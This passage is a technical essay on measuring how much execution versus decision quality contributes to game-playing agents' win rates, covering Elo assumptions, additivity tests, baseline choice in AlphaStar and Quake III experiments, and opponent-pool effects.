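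The effect of strategy on the result also depends on match length. Over 35 legs, the benefit of taking the opponent's score into account rises to as much as 2.3 percentage points. Between equal players, each percentage point added to the chance of winning a leg adds nearly five to the chance of winning a match this long. In much longer matches, the benefit usually shrinks toward zero because the better player wins almost every time with either policy. This is the ceiling effect again, although only the match length has changed.

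Haugh and Wang found an exception in two evenly matched players, Chisnall and Cross. Chisnall is a slight underdog if he ignores Cross's score and a slight favourite if he takes it into account. In a match of thousands of legs, that difference would nearly decide the result. The same small strategic advantage can therefore add less than one percentage point to a player's win rate or almost 100, depending on the number of legs.

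A player's accuracy can affect his opponent's decisions as well as his own. Single 10 is the right target for Anderson partly because of Aspinall's chance of finishing from 150. In some games, players can exploit this by hiding their accuracy. Archibald studied "hustling", in which a player pretends to be less accurate than he is, in repeated games where one player's gain is the other's loss. He found a strategy that fully protects the opponent, guaranteeing him the same payoff as if he knew the player's true accuracy.

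## Can a different scale make the contributions add up?

The contributions of execution and decisions may not add up even when measured in Elo points, which have no ceiling or floor. Elo differences do add up across players: if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200. But that sum compares three players, so it doesn't imply that execution worth 100 points and decisions worth 100 points make one player 200 points better.

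### What Elo assumes about players

Elo rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. Each player i has a strength π_i, and

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j)

The odds are then π_i/π_j. If x is the logarithm of π, the log-odds are x_i − x_j, and an Elo rating is x rescaled so that one unit equals about 174 points. The model assumes that one number is enough to describe each player's strength, and that the odds depend only on the difference between two players' numbers.

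That assumption can be false. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that it requires the log-odds of i beating j and of j beating k to sum to the log-odds of i beating k. If A beats B in 76% of games and B beats C in 76%, A must beat C in 90.9%. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, but so do some games where the players have a clear order of strength. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is favoured against both opponents, but over one game against each of the others, A averages 1.10 points and B averages 1.40. If each pair plays equally often, Elo ratings fitted to the results rank players by total score, so they put B above A.

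Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, Go and StarCraft, and rejected it on all eight. In most of these tests, they estimated ratings from some of the games and checked whether those ratings improved a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining games. If the model were right, the ratings would add nothing. Yet Elo predicted StarCraft results better than a method that estimates a separate win rate for each pair of players, largely because the average player had only about 39 games on record. Elo can therefore predict results well even when it doesn't describe the game accurately.

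Singh and Davidov (2026) say in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers rarely check the assumption. They prove that their tests can't detect a violation if the comparisons form a tree, a network with no closed loops. Their proof covers results with margins, such as basketball scores, but the same limit holds for wins and losses. A four-cell experiment is a tree if all four agents play the same opponent and never each other. Any four win rates between 0 and 1 then convert to four rating gaps, which the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whatever the game. To test the model, an experimenter would also have to make the four agents play one another.

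Even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit would not show that the contributions of execution and decisions add up. In the invented table at the start, the agent with both improvements led its opponent by 512 points, and the contributions would have added up if it had led by 770. Bradley-Terry can fit either lead, or any other, because it treats the four agents as unrelated players.

### Adding up teammates in Quake III

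A 2018 experiment by DeepMind shows what the extra assumption looks like when someone writes it down. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Elo's chess formula covers one player against one other, so the researchers needed a rule for teams. They assumed that a team's rating is the total of its players' individual ratings, which gives

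P(blue wins) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(blue total − red total)/400))

If agent A's rating is 100 points above agent B's, a team of A and B leads a team of two Bs by 100 points and wins 64% of games. A team of two As leads the two Bs by 200 points and wins 76%, so the second A adds as many points as the first.

Real teammates might not behave like this. A second copy of A might add less than the first if both chase the flag and leave their base undefended, or more if A needs a partner who understands its plans. The Bradley-Terry model allows either, since an analyst could treat each pair as a single player with its own rating. Summing the players' ratings is a separate assumption, which Jaderberg and colleagues call "our additive assumption".

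Another part of the same paper suggests how it could fail. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, played a pair of agents on one fixed map. After six hours they were winning consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their own flag captures. Coordination is a property of the pair, so a sum of individual ratings cannot represent it. This is only a hint, because the testers' hours of practice on that map may also explain their wins. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

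Adding Elo points for execution to Elo points for decisions applies the same assumption to two abilities within one player, and only data from the four cells can support it.

### Why four cells can never refute additivity

Elo might be the wrong scale. For a large class of four-cell tables, there is always another scale on which the contributions add up, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose that each improvement raises the win rate whether or not the other is in place. Then v00 is the lowest of the four win rates and v11 is the highest. Suppose also that v10 is below v01, as in the invented table. Define a new scale f by

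f(v00) = 0, f(v10) = 1, f(v01) = 2, f(v11) = 3

and join these points with straight lines, continuing upward beyond both ends. A higher win rate always gets a higher score, so f is an increasing rescaling, just as Elo is. The interaction on it is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. If v10 is above v01, swap the 1 and the 2. If they are equal, use the scores 0, 1, 1 and 2.

So one such table cannot refute the claim that the contributions of execution and decisions add up on some scale. More games would make the four win rates more precise but would not change this, because the proof works for any four numbers in this order.

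Many different scales make the contributions add up. The scores 0, a, b and a + b do so for any positive a smaller than b, but execution's share depends on the values chosen.

| Agent | Win rate | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Better execution | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Better decisions | 0.80 | 2 | 9 |
| Both | 0.95 | 3 | 10 |
| Execution's share | | 33% | 10% |

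Both scales remove the interaction completely and rank the agents correctly. Other scales can give execution any share above zero and below 50%. The only constant across these scales is that execution's share is smaller, which was already clear because 0.70 is less than 0.80.

### Removable interactions

Psychologists ran into this problem in memory experiments. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) considers a typical result, in which the chance of a correct answer falls faster over time in one condition than in another. This interaction does not by itself show that people forget faster in that condition, because the experiment measures correct answers, not the quality of the memory behind them. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the two. The interaction in memory quality remained under two of them, disappeared under the third and reversed under the fourth.

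An interaction is called removable if some increasing rescaling can eliminate it. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives a driving example borrowed from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The two increases are equal when measured in speed but not when measured in time. Both descriptions are correct, but a driver who wants to arrive early should still use the minutes.

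Wagenmakers and colleagues also tested how well psychologists understood this by showing 100 students and academics invented results. Only four correctly identified the removable interaction. The researchers then examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable, judging some by eye because the articles gave too little statistical detail.

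Crossovers are the interactions that no increasing rescaling can remove. Suppose plan B is better than plan A only if the agent is accurate. The inaccurate agent wins 40% of games with plan A and 30% with plan B, while the accurate agent wins 60% with plan A and 70% with plan B.

| Scale | Plan B minus plan A, inaccurate agent | Plan B minus plan A, accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | −0.10 | +0.10 |
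| Elo points | −77 | +77 |
| Square of the win rate | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Square root of the win rate | −0.085 | +0.062 |

No increasing scale can make these contributions add up. Such a scale can change the size of each effect, but it keeps 30% below 40% and 70% above 60%, so switching to plan B always hurts the inaccurate agent and helps the accurate one. If the contributions added up, switching would have the same effect on both. The choice between treble 19 and treble 20 in darts has the same form, with average points in place of win rates.

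Even with a crossover, which plan is better on average still depends on the scale. Averaged over the two agents, plan B is exactly as good as plan A in win rate, better on the squared scale and worse on the square-root scale. A four-cell table has two main effects (each factor's average effect) and an interaction. This result fits the more general claim in *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable.

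As in the earlier example of the attack and the defence, the crossover disappears if "better decisions" means choosing well between the plans. An agent that always follows plan A wins 40% of games when inaccurate and 60% when accurate, while a good chooser wins 40% and 70%. Strictly, no increasing scale can make this add up, because better decisions raise the win rate only when the agent is accurate. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such an interaction "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on an exact tie. If the good chooser won 40.1% when inaccurate, all four win rates would differ and be in the right order, so the proof above would apply, but it would take millions of games to tell 40.1% from 40.0%.

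### Testing additivity with three levels

An experiment with at least three levels of execution and three of decision quality can refute additivity even without a crossover. The economist Gérard Debreu introduced the relevant theory, additive conjoint measurement, in 1960, and *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (Luce and Tukey, 1964) developed it for psychology. The theory gives the conditions under which an ordering of combinations is enough to put their components on scales that add. Momentum, an example from *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986), is a simple case. It equals mass times velocity, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of mass and velocity.

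Loftus illustrates the main test with two small tables. One of them, with his numbers read as win rates, is

| | Poor decisions | Fair decisions | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow execution | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Medium execution | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Fast execution | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every improvement helps everywhere, so any two rows and any two columns form a four-cell table that some scale makes additive. But no single scale works for all nine cells. To see why, suppose there were one, so that each cell's score was an execution part plus a decisions part. Since 0.70 is more than 0.65,

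fast + fair > medium + good

and since 0.45 is more than 0.35,

medium + poor > slow + fair

Adding the two inequalities puts "medium" and "fair" on both sides. Cancelling them leaves

fast + poor > slow + good

But the table has 0.50 for fast execution with poor decisions and 0.55 for slow execution with good ones. This contradicts what the assumption implies, so the contributions can't add up on any increasing scale. This test is called double cancellation, after the two terms that drop out.

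Loftus's other table has 0.40 in place of the 0.55 and is otherwise identical. This change removes the contradiction, and it is easy to find a scale on which the contributions add up. On one such scale, slow, medium and fast execution get 0, 4 and 6 points, and poor, fair and good decisions get 0, 2 and 3. The nine totals come in the same order as the nine win rates, and the two cells tied at 0.50 have equal totals.

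The result therefore depends on a single cell, so the test needs many games. With 400 games per cell and no draws, the difference between win rates of 0.50 and 0.55 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the two cells could easily appear in the wrong order by chance. At 1,600 games per cell, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. Adding levels gives more chances to find a violation (five levels of each factor allow 100 tests), but also more chances for a false alarm.

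Adding more levels of each factor also narrows the choice of scale. When both factors vary finely enough and their contributions add up, we can change only the scale's zero point and unit, and neither affects a share. Small tables can leave much more choice, as the four-cell example did. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite table has only one solution.

### The scale that works for an n-step plan

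The model in which an agent must complete n steps, each with probability q, shows what such a scale looks like. Its win rate is p = q^n. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

−log p = n × (−log q)

Both sides are positive, so we can take logarithms again:

log(−log p) = log n + log(−log q)

Plan length and accuracy now contribute separate terms. Because log(−log p) falls as the win rate rises, we reverse its sign and use −log(−log p) as the score. On that scale, halving the number of steps adds log 2, or 0.69, at any accuracy, and raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 per step adds 2.35 at any plan length.

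For the earlier example, with a ten-step plan cut to five, execution's share depends on the scale as follows.

| Scale | Execution's share if improved first | Execution's share if improved last |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 92% | 60% |
| Elo | 80% | 72% |
| −log(−log p) | 77% | 77% |

The four cells alone allow any share between 50% and 100%. The 77% comes from requiring the same scale to work for every plan length and every accuracy, so it depends on how correctly the model describes the game.

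The right scale depends on the game. Suppose an agent launches n raids, each succeeding independently with probability q, and wins if at least one succeeds. It loses only if they all fail, so 1 − p = (1 − q)^n, and the contributions add on the scale log(−log(1 − p)). If better execution raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 and better planning makes time for two raids instead of one, the win rates are 20% with neither improvement, 36% with better planning, 50% with better execution and 75% with both.

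On the scale that worked for the ten-step plan, planning now adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.88 if it comes last. In Elo, it adds 141 points if it comes first and 191 if it comes last, but for the agent that had to complete every step, it added 172 points first and 125 last. Compared with the scale on which the contributions add up, Elo therefore overstates the value of planning when it comes first in one game and understates it in the other. No fixed conversion from win rate could make the contributions add up in both games.

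Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists, so understanding a game well may not be enough to find one. In their own field, a model of decision-making may be additive in how fast a person gathers evidence, but that speed may depend nonlinearly on the firing of neurons. They also reject the idea that log-odds are special because some set of results happens to add up on that scale. They suggest trying several plausible scales and putting more trust in patterns that hold on all of them. In the ten-step example, execution contributes more than planning on all three scales, but its share ranges from 60% to 92%.

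Even on the right scale for a game, a share can't be converted into a number of wins. For small error rates, −log p is roughly the average number of mistakes an agent would make if it carried every plan through to the end. Planning halves that number, and better execution divides it by about ten. Measured in logarithms, planning accounts for 23% of the combined reduction. Together, the two improvements add 60 wins per 100 games, and 23% of 60 is about 14. But planning adds 24 wins if it comes first and 5 if it comes last.

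## Which weaker agent should serve as the baseline?

How much an agent's execution contributes depends on which weaker execution an analyst compares it with. The baseline could be, for example, no actions, random actions, the speed of an average person, the speed of a professional or the opponent's own speed. These baselines can give very different answers even when the scale and the opponents stay the same.

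### AlphaStar under seven action limits

In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of AlphaStar with different action limits. The standard limit was 22 actions in five seconds, and they also tested 0, 10, 25, 50 and 200% of that limit, as well as no limit.

The experiment was smaller than the main AlphaStar project. It used one map, both players always played Protoss (one of the game's three races), and training stopped after 10 billion steps. The agents practised only against themselves and their own past versions. The researchers estimated each rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents, which included agents trained to follow 17 strategies and 40 early, relatively weak agents from the full training run.

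| Action limit | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating | Standard agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1,540 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 395 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 121 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 4 |
| 100% (standard) | 22 | 1,540 | 0 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 129 |
| None | no limit | 1,392 | 148 |

The standard agent's speed adds 1,540 points to its rating when the baseline takes no actions, 395 when the baseline acts at a tenth of its speed, and only 4 when the baseline acts at half its speed. These are 100%, 26% and 0.3% of the standard agent's rating. Doubling the speed limit lowered the rating by 129 points.

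The 4-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Under the rating formula printed in the paper, a single rating based on 11,000 evenly matched games has a standard error of about 8 points. Training the same agent twice can also produce different ratings, and extra test games don't reduce that variation. The 395-point difference is far too large to be sampling error, but the win rate it corresponds to is uncertain because the paper's formula differs from the usual Elo formula. An approximation printed beside the paper's formula gives a win rate of 84%, which falls between the results of those two formulas.

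Under the zero limit, execution gets credit for the agent's entire rating only because an agent that isn't allowed to act is equivalent to the motionless bot, which is rated zero. Good decisions can't raise such an agent's rating either, so v00 and v01 are equal in a four-cell table with this baseline, and decisions contribute nothing if they are added before execution.

A baseline that executes at random is nearly as extreme. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) describes a simple fighting game in which one winning move requires a player to hold an attack for 15 consecutive steps and then choose a direction. The paper puts the chance that random button presses produce this sequence at about 0.001%. An agent whose choices came out as random presses would almost never perform the move, however well it judged when to use it.

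Decisions need a baseline too. In related experiments, Vinyals and colleagues changed how AlphaStar learned from human games.

| How the agent learned | Elo rating | Full agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| No human games | 149 | 1,391 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 | 604 |
| Imitation, then practice against agents | 1,020 | 520 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator | 1,400 | 140 |
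| The same, with guidance from human build orders (full agent) | 1,540 | 0 |

An analyst could report 4 rating points for speed and 1,391 for decisions, or 1,540 for speed and 140 for decisions. All four numbers come from the same paper and rating scale.

### Which human?

People differ from agents in several ways at once, which complicates a human baseline, even though it seems more natural than a limit of zero. In games on the public servers, the final AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute as Protoss, while human players averaged 165. At the 99.9th percentile, the agent reached 503 and the humans 739. The humans also had a higher average in raw actions per minute, which include redundant clicks, at 234 to AlphaStar's 205. Matching AlphaStar to human speed could therefore mean slowing it down or speeding it up, depending on the measure. Vinyals and colleagues also warn that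 action counts are hard to compare, since a computer can carry out quite different actions precisely from one step to the next.

The Quake III agents had a clearer advantage over people, but only at short range. Jaderberg and colleagues measured how quickly players tagged opponents, which sends the tagged player back to base. After a nearby opponent came into view, agents attempted a tag in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. Agents hit with 80% of their tags and humans with 48%. Humans did better at long range, probably because they saw the game at a higher resolution and had finer control. Tags from more than five map units away made up 17% of human tags and 0.5% of agent tags. A baseline with human execution in every respect would be slower and less accurate than the agents up close but better at a distance.

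Whether the baseline is an average or a strong human may matter less for some parts of execution than for others. Among the 40 people in the Quake III study, response times did not differ significantly between the strongest fifth and the rest. But in StarCraft, Korzekwa's replays showed wide differences in combat speed even among professionals.

A single person's speed also varies from moment to moment. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) models this by dividing each agent's delay into thinking time, mechanical delay and a recovery period, and drawing each from a skewed distribution in which most delays are short and a few are long. Each agent has its own averages, chosen from the range expected of real players. Using such agents as the baseline would give a range of estimates for execution's contribution to the win rate instead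 of one number.

If the baseline agent acts at the opponent's speed, speed's contribution is the value of a speed advantage over that opponent. Vinyals and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games. They played it against itself under action limits from 0 to 200% of the standard. Because both sides used the same rule for choosing actions, any difference from a 50% win rate came from the limits or from chance. They concluded that the standard limit did not affect this agent's performance.

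In the main experiment, however, the agent with no limit was 148 points weaker than the one with the standard limit. The two results are compatible because the researchers changed the imitator's limit after it had finished learning, while the agents in the main experiment learned under theirs.

### Slowing a trained agent or training a slower one

To build the weaker agent, a researcher can either weaken a trained agent's execution without letting it learn again (a frozen impairment) or train a separate agent from the start under the weaker execution (a retrained limit). For example, the researcher could train one agent at full speed and another at half speed, then test each at both speeds against the same opponent.

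| | Tested at half speed | Tested at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at half speed | 65% | 70% |
| Trained at full speed | 35% | 80% |

An agent trained at half speed wins 15 percentage points less than the full-speed agent when each plays at its own speed. Slowing the full-speed agent to half speed without retraining it lowers its win rate by 45 points. Using this slowed agent as the baseline exaggerates the importance of speed, because the extra 30 points are lost to plans that still assume the old speed. For example, the agent may keep starting three attacks at once when it can now control only one.

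Speeding up the agent trained at half speed adds 5 points, because it has never learned to use the extra actions. This may be why the standard limit made no difference to the AlphaStar imitator, which had learned from people's games and may rarely have tried to act faster than the limit allowed.

Neither freezing the agent nor retraining it holds decision quality fixed. A frozen agent keeps the same rule for choosing actions, but the same choices can become bad ones when its execution gets worse. A retrained agent may learn different choices that better suit its new speed, but training may not find equally good ones at every speed.

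Darts avoids the second problem because a computer can calculate the best target for any level of accuracy. A player whose aim deteriorates but who keeps throwing at treble 20 is like a frozen agent, while one who switches to the new best target is like an ideally retrained agent. In StarCraft, nobody can calculate the best strategy for each action limit, so the result of an agent retrained under a limit also depends on how well the training worked.

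The AlphaStar experiment suggests that loosening an agent's action limit can lead it to learn worse decisions. Against fixed opponents, a looser limit can't lower an agent's best possible win rate, because the agent can ignore the extra actions. The agent with a 200% limit could therefore have matched the standard agent, but it scored 129 points lower. Unless that gap was chance, training must have led it to worse choices against those opponents. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have spent more of its training refining its control of individual units than learning varied strategies.

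Its training opponents are another possible cause. The agents trained against themselves and their past versions, so an agent with a looser limit presumably faced faster opponents and may have prepared for a faster game than the test agents played. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Under either one, −129 points doesn't measure how much speed is worth to an agent whose decisions stay equally good.

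### The impaired Quake III agents

Jaderberg and colleagues used frozen impairments in 2018. They reduced the agents' tagging accuracy by discarding some of their tags during games against a team of built-in bots set to the middle of five skill levels. With their normal accuracy of 80%, the agents won about 100% of games. At 40%, which is below the human average, they still won 90%.

The researchers slowed the agents down by discarding some of the agents' attempts to tag, so successful tags came later on average. The win rate did not fall until the average time to a successful tag passed 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, the win rate was 85%.

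These results suggest that the agents did not depend on superhuman tagging to beat the bots, but they are weaker evidence of how much the tagging helped. A successful tag normally took the agents 233 milliseconds and humans 627, and the slowest setting covered only a little over half of that gap. The method couldn't slow the agents much further because discarding more than 90% of tag attempts stopped having the intended effect. It also delayed only tags, so the agents still saw their opponents and moved around the map as quickly as before.

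The opponents were also so weak that the ceiling effect could hide a large loss even where the win rate did not fall. If the reported 100% means at least 99.5%, the drops that did appear are large in Elo terms. The fall to 90% at low accuracy is a loss of more than 530 points, and the fall to 85% at 448 milliseconds is a loss of more than 600.

Slow bots could also hide a loss. The middle-level bots had a reaction-time setting of 3.0, while the strongest bots had a setting of 0. An extra tenth of a second of delay may not matter if an agent normally tags its opponent long before the opponent can respond, but it could decide who tags first against a faster opponent.

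The impaired agents, whose accuracy was similar to that of humans, still won more often against the bots than humans did, but their average margin in captured flags was about the same. An analyst would therefore attribute most of the agents' advantage over people in these games to accuracy if they measured the margin, but not if they counted wins.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the impaired agents' results only a lower bound on their potential, because the agents might have adapted if retrained. An agent trained with 40% accuracy might avoid duels or guard its flag more closely. If it then won 96% of games instead of 90%, the extra accuracy would add 4 percentage points instead of 10.

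A frozen impairment estimates how an existing agent would perform if a tournament organiser suddenly imposed a speed limit, whereas a retrained limit estimates how strong an agent the developers could have built if they had known about the limit from the start.

### Experiments on speed and delay in 2026

More recent experiments confirm that acting faster doesn't always help. McDonald and colleagues varied the delay between choosing an action and carrying it out in their fighting game. With no delay, the agents could react perfectly to every attack, so they only waited and reacted. As the delay grew, they had to predict more attacks because they couldn't react in time. At very long delays, play became almost random. Changing execution therefore changed which decisions mattered. An agent that is good at predicting attacks would gain little from that skill if it always had time to react.

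In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) let Street Fighter II agents learn both which action to take and how long to hold it. In most cases, the agents performed best when they held actions for a long time and so responded slowly. This may partly reflect how they learned, because longer actions leave fewer decisions between a choice and its result. As with AlphaStar, an agent trained to act more often differs in more than its execution.

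Language models can also make poor use of control over timing. *GTAGym* (2026) tests GPT-6.1-Sol on 103 tasks in Grand Theft Auto V, with the game paused while the model thinks. The model completed 66.3% of tasks when it could hold a key for at most half a second, 62.1% with a one-second cap and 60.5% with a two-second cap. The shortest cap helped most with following and intercepting targets, where shorter actions let the model check the screen more often. Under the two-second cap, the model could still have chosen short actions, but two thirds of its actions lasted more than a second. The differences are only a few tasks, so chance may explain part of them.

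*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to divide a loss of performance directly. It uses a scene from the shooter Doom in which the player turns on the spot and fires at approaching enemies. A small neural network trained to imitate a scripted "teacher" was less accurate than the teacher. To find out how much of the difference came from late decisions and how much from worse ones, the researchers added a third player. It used the teacher's rules, but before each decision it had to wait for the network's answer, which it then ignored.

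In the first study, the teacher hit with 95.5% of its shots, the delayed teacher with 86.8% and the network with 80.0%. Delay therefore lowered the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by another 6.8. These figures depend on the order in which delay and worse decisions are introduced. The study did not test the network without delay, so it measured the effect of delay only on a player with the teacher's decisions. The same delay might lower the network's hit rate by more or less.

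A further comparison hints that delay lowered the network's hit rate more than the teacher's. The network hit with 98.6% of its shots when the researchers rounded delays down to whole steps of the game's clock, which removed almost all of the delay, and with 83.8% when the game ran in real time. That drop of 14.8 points is well above the teacher's 8.7, although the two ways of running the game may differ in more than the delay.

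The baseline in this experiment also included the computer. On the first machine, which ran Windows, three studies measured a loss of 6.5 to 8.7 points from delay. On a Linux machine that rarely missed a step of the game, delay caused no measurable loss, while worse decisions still caused a loss of 5.6 points. When Shin and colleagues took delays recorded on the first machine and imposed them on every player on the second, the loss from delay rose to 9.8 points. Depending on the machine, delay therefore accounted for more than half of the network's shortfall or for no measurable part of it.

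Retraining the network on situations from its own games, labelled with the teacher's choices, improved its accuracy on the first machine by 2.6 points in a test on 56 new games. Retraining also helped by 3.1 points on the machine with almost no delay, so most of the gain probably came from better decisions in general rather than from learning to cope with delay. A comparison between a frozen and a retrained agent can therefore mix adaptation to a limit with the ordinary benefits of more suitable training.

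Slowing the same network's actions can help in one setting and hurt in another. In the scene with approaching enemies, holding each action for two extra steps reduced the network's accuracy by 58.9 percentage points. In a second scene, where the player earns points by advancing down a corridor, holding actions for one extra step reduced the average score by 21.9 points, but holding them for four raised it by 46.4. The value of the network's normal responsiveness in the corridor is therefore positive when measured against the one-step version and negative when measured against the four-step version.

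A deadline can eliminate the value of good decisions. Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which a program had 400 milliseconds to reject each defective part. With no added delay, a perfect inspector's decisions saved 0.84 cost units per part compared with an imperfect network's. Delays of up to 380 milliseconds barely worsened the perfect inspector's results. Once every answer came after the deadline, every part passed, so the inspector and the network did equally badly.

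The choice of game speed can also change which agent looks better. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares GPT-6.1-Sol with Jev, a faster decision model, on six types of game. GPT-6.1-Sol scored higher in five of the six when the games paused while the models thought. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. An analyst who used the paused games as the baseline would conclude that GPT-6.1-Sol usually made better decisions and scored lower in the live games because it was slow. But if decision quality includes choosing in time to act, GPT-6.1-Sol made worse decisions than Jev in the live games.

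## How does the answer change with the opponents?

Researchers usually test an agent against a mixture of opponents and report its average win rate. Converting that average to Elo can make two independent improvements look as if they depend on each other. The choice of opponents can also change execution's share of the gain, even when the order of the improvements doesn't matter.

### Averaging over weak and strong opponents

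Suppose that better execution and better decisions are each worth 200 Elo points against every opponent, and 400 points together. Half the opponents are 400 points weaker than the baseline agent, and half are 400 points stronger.

| Improvements | Win rate against weak opponents | Win rate against strong opponents | Average win rate | Average converted to Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
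| One | 96.9% | 24.0% | 60.5% | 74 |
| Both | 99.0% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 186 |

In the last column, an improvement is worth 74 points if it comes first and 112 if it comes second. Execution therefore accounts for 40% of the gain if it is improved first and 60% if it is improved second, although its true value is 200 points in both cases.

The error comes from the conversion, which assumes a single opponent, because the average of two different logistic curves is not a logistic curve. The baseline agent wins half its games but never meets an equal opponent. It almost always beats the weak opponents and loses to the strong ones, and the curve is nearly flat in both places. An extra Elo point adds only 0.05 percentage points to its average win rate, compared with 0.14 against an equal opponent. As the agent improves, it approaches the strong opponents' level, where the curve is steeper.

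The size of the error follows from the slope formula. Let p be the win rate against one opponent and P the average over the whole pool. For a small improvement,

apparent Elo gain / true Elo gain = average of p(1 − p) / [P(1 − P)] = 1 − variance of p / [P(1 − P)]

The ratio is 1 only if the agent has the same win rate against every opponent. Otherwise it is below 1, so averaging makes an Elo gain look smaller than it is. In the example, the ratio is 0.33 for the baseline agent, 0.44 after one improvement and 0.68 after both.

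A factor can multiply the odds of winning by the same amount against every opponent and still multiply them by less in the combined data. Statisticians call this property of odds non-collapsibility. It happens even if every agent plays the same opponents equally often, and playing more games doesn't remove it.

Averaging can also hide a real interaction. If the two improvements together were worth only 341 points instead of 400, the average win rates would convert to 74 points for each improvement. An analyst would see no interaction, although the improvements overlapped by 59 points.

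Percentage points don't have this problem, because the average gain is the average of the gains against each opponent. But the mix of opponents still affects the interaction. In this example, the two improvements add up in win rate if about 74% of the opponents are weak. The interaction is negative with more weak opponents than that and positive with fewer.

### Fitting each opponent's rating

An analyst can avoid the conversion error by giving each opponent its own rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that fitted Elo ratings make each player's predicted total score equal its actual total. Suppose the agent with both improvements plays one game against a weak opponent rated −400 and one against a strong opponent rated +400. On average it scores 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49 points, and only a rating of 400 predicts this total. An analyst gets the figure of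 186 by treating the 1.49 points as the result of two games against an opponent rated 0.

This method needs accurate ratings for the opponents. It also assumes that an improvement is worth the same number of points against all of them, which may not be true if they play in different styles.

Suppose some opponents attack early and others build up their economy first. Fast execution helps most against the attackers, and good planning helps most against the builders.

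| Improvements | Win rate against attackers | Win rate against builders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Better execution | 60% | 30% |
| Better decisions | 30% | 60% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

Neither column has an interaction, so the order doesn't matter. Yet execution accounts for 80% of the gain against attackers and 20% against builders. Its share is 50% in a pool with equal numbers of each, and 74% in a pool of nine attackers and one builder. Each of these figures is correct for its own pool.

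If attackers usually beat builders, the agent with only better execution is also part of a cycle in which it beats attackers, attackers beat builders, and builders beat it. No set of ratings can represent all three results.

### Cycles and duplicate players

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest cycle. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the winner of each pair is certain.

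The ratings also depend on how many copies of each player are in the pool. Suppose the favourite in each matchup wins 99% of the time instead of always, which keeps the ratings finite. Adding a second scissors player gives rock another easy opponent and paper another difficult one. An ordinary Elo fit, with every pair playing equally often, then puts rock 179 points above paper, even though paper still beats rock 99% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues use the same example but average the log-odds directly, which makes rock's lead 400 points.

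AI researchers can easily create duplicates by accident, because a single training run can produce dozens of similar agents. For example, the test agents that Vinyals and colleagues used to rate AlphaStar under different action limits included 40 early agents from one training run. If many of those played alike, their shared weaknesses strongly influenced the ratings.

Balduzzi and colleagues separate the part of the results that ratings can explain from the cyclic part that they can't. They convert each win rate to log-odds, then set each player's rating to its average log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting zero against itself. Subtracting the difference between two players' ratings from their log-odds leaves the cyclic part. In this example, A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and C beats A 64% of the time. Converted to Elo points, the ratings are 33 for A, 0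 for B and −33 for C.

| Pair | Actual lead | Lead explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 200 | 33 | 167 |
| B over C | 200 | 33 | 167 |
| C over A | 100 | −67 | 167 |

Most of each result here is cyclic. Ratings can explain the results fully only if the three leads around every such loop add up to zero, and here they add up to 500. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that a given table of results can be split into a rating part and a cyclic part in exactly one way. But the split can change when a player joins or leaves. Without C, A's rating lead over B would be 200 points instead of 33.

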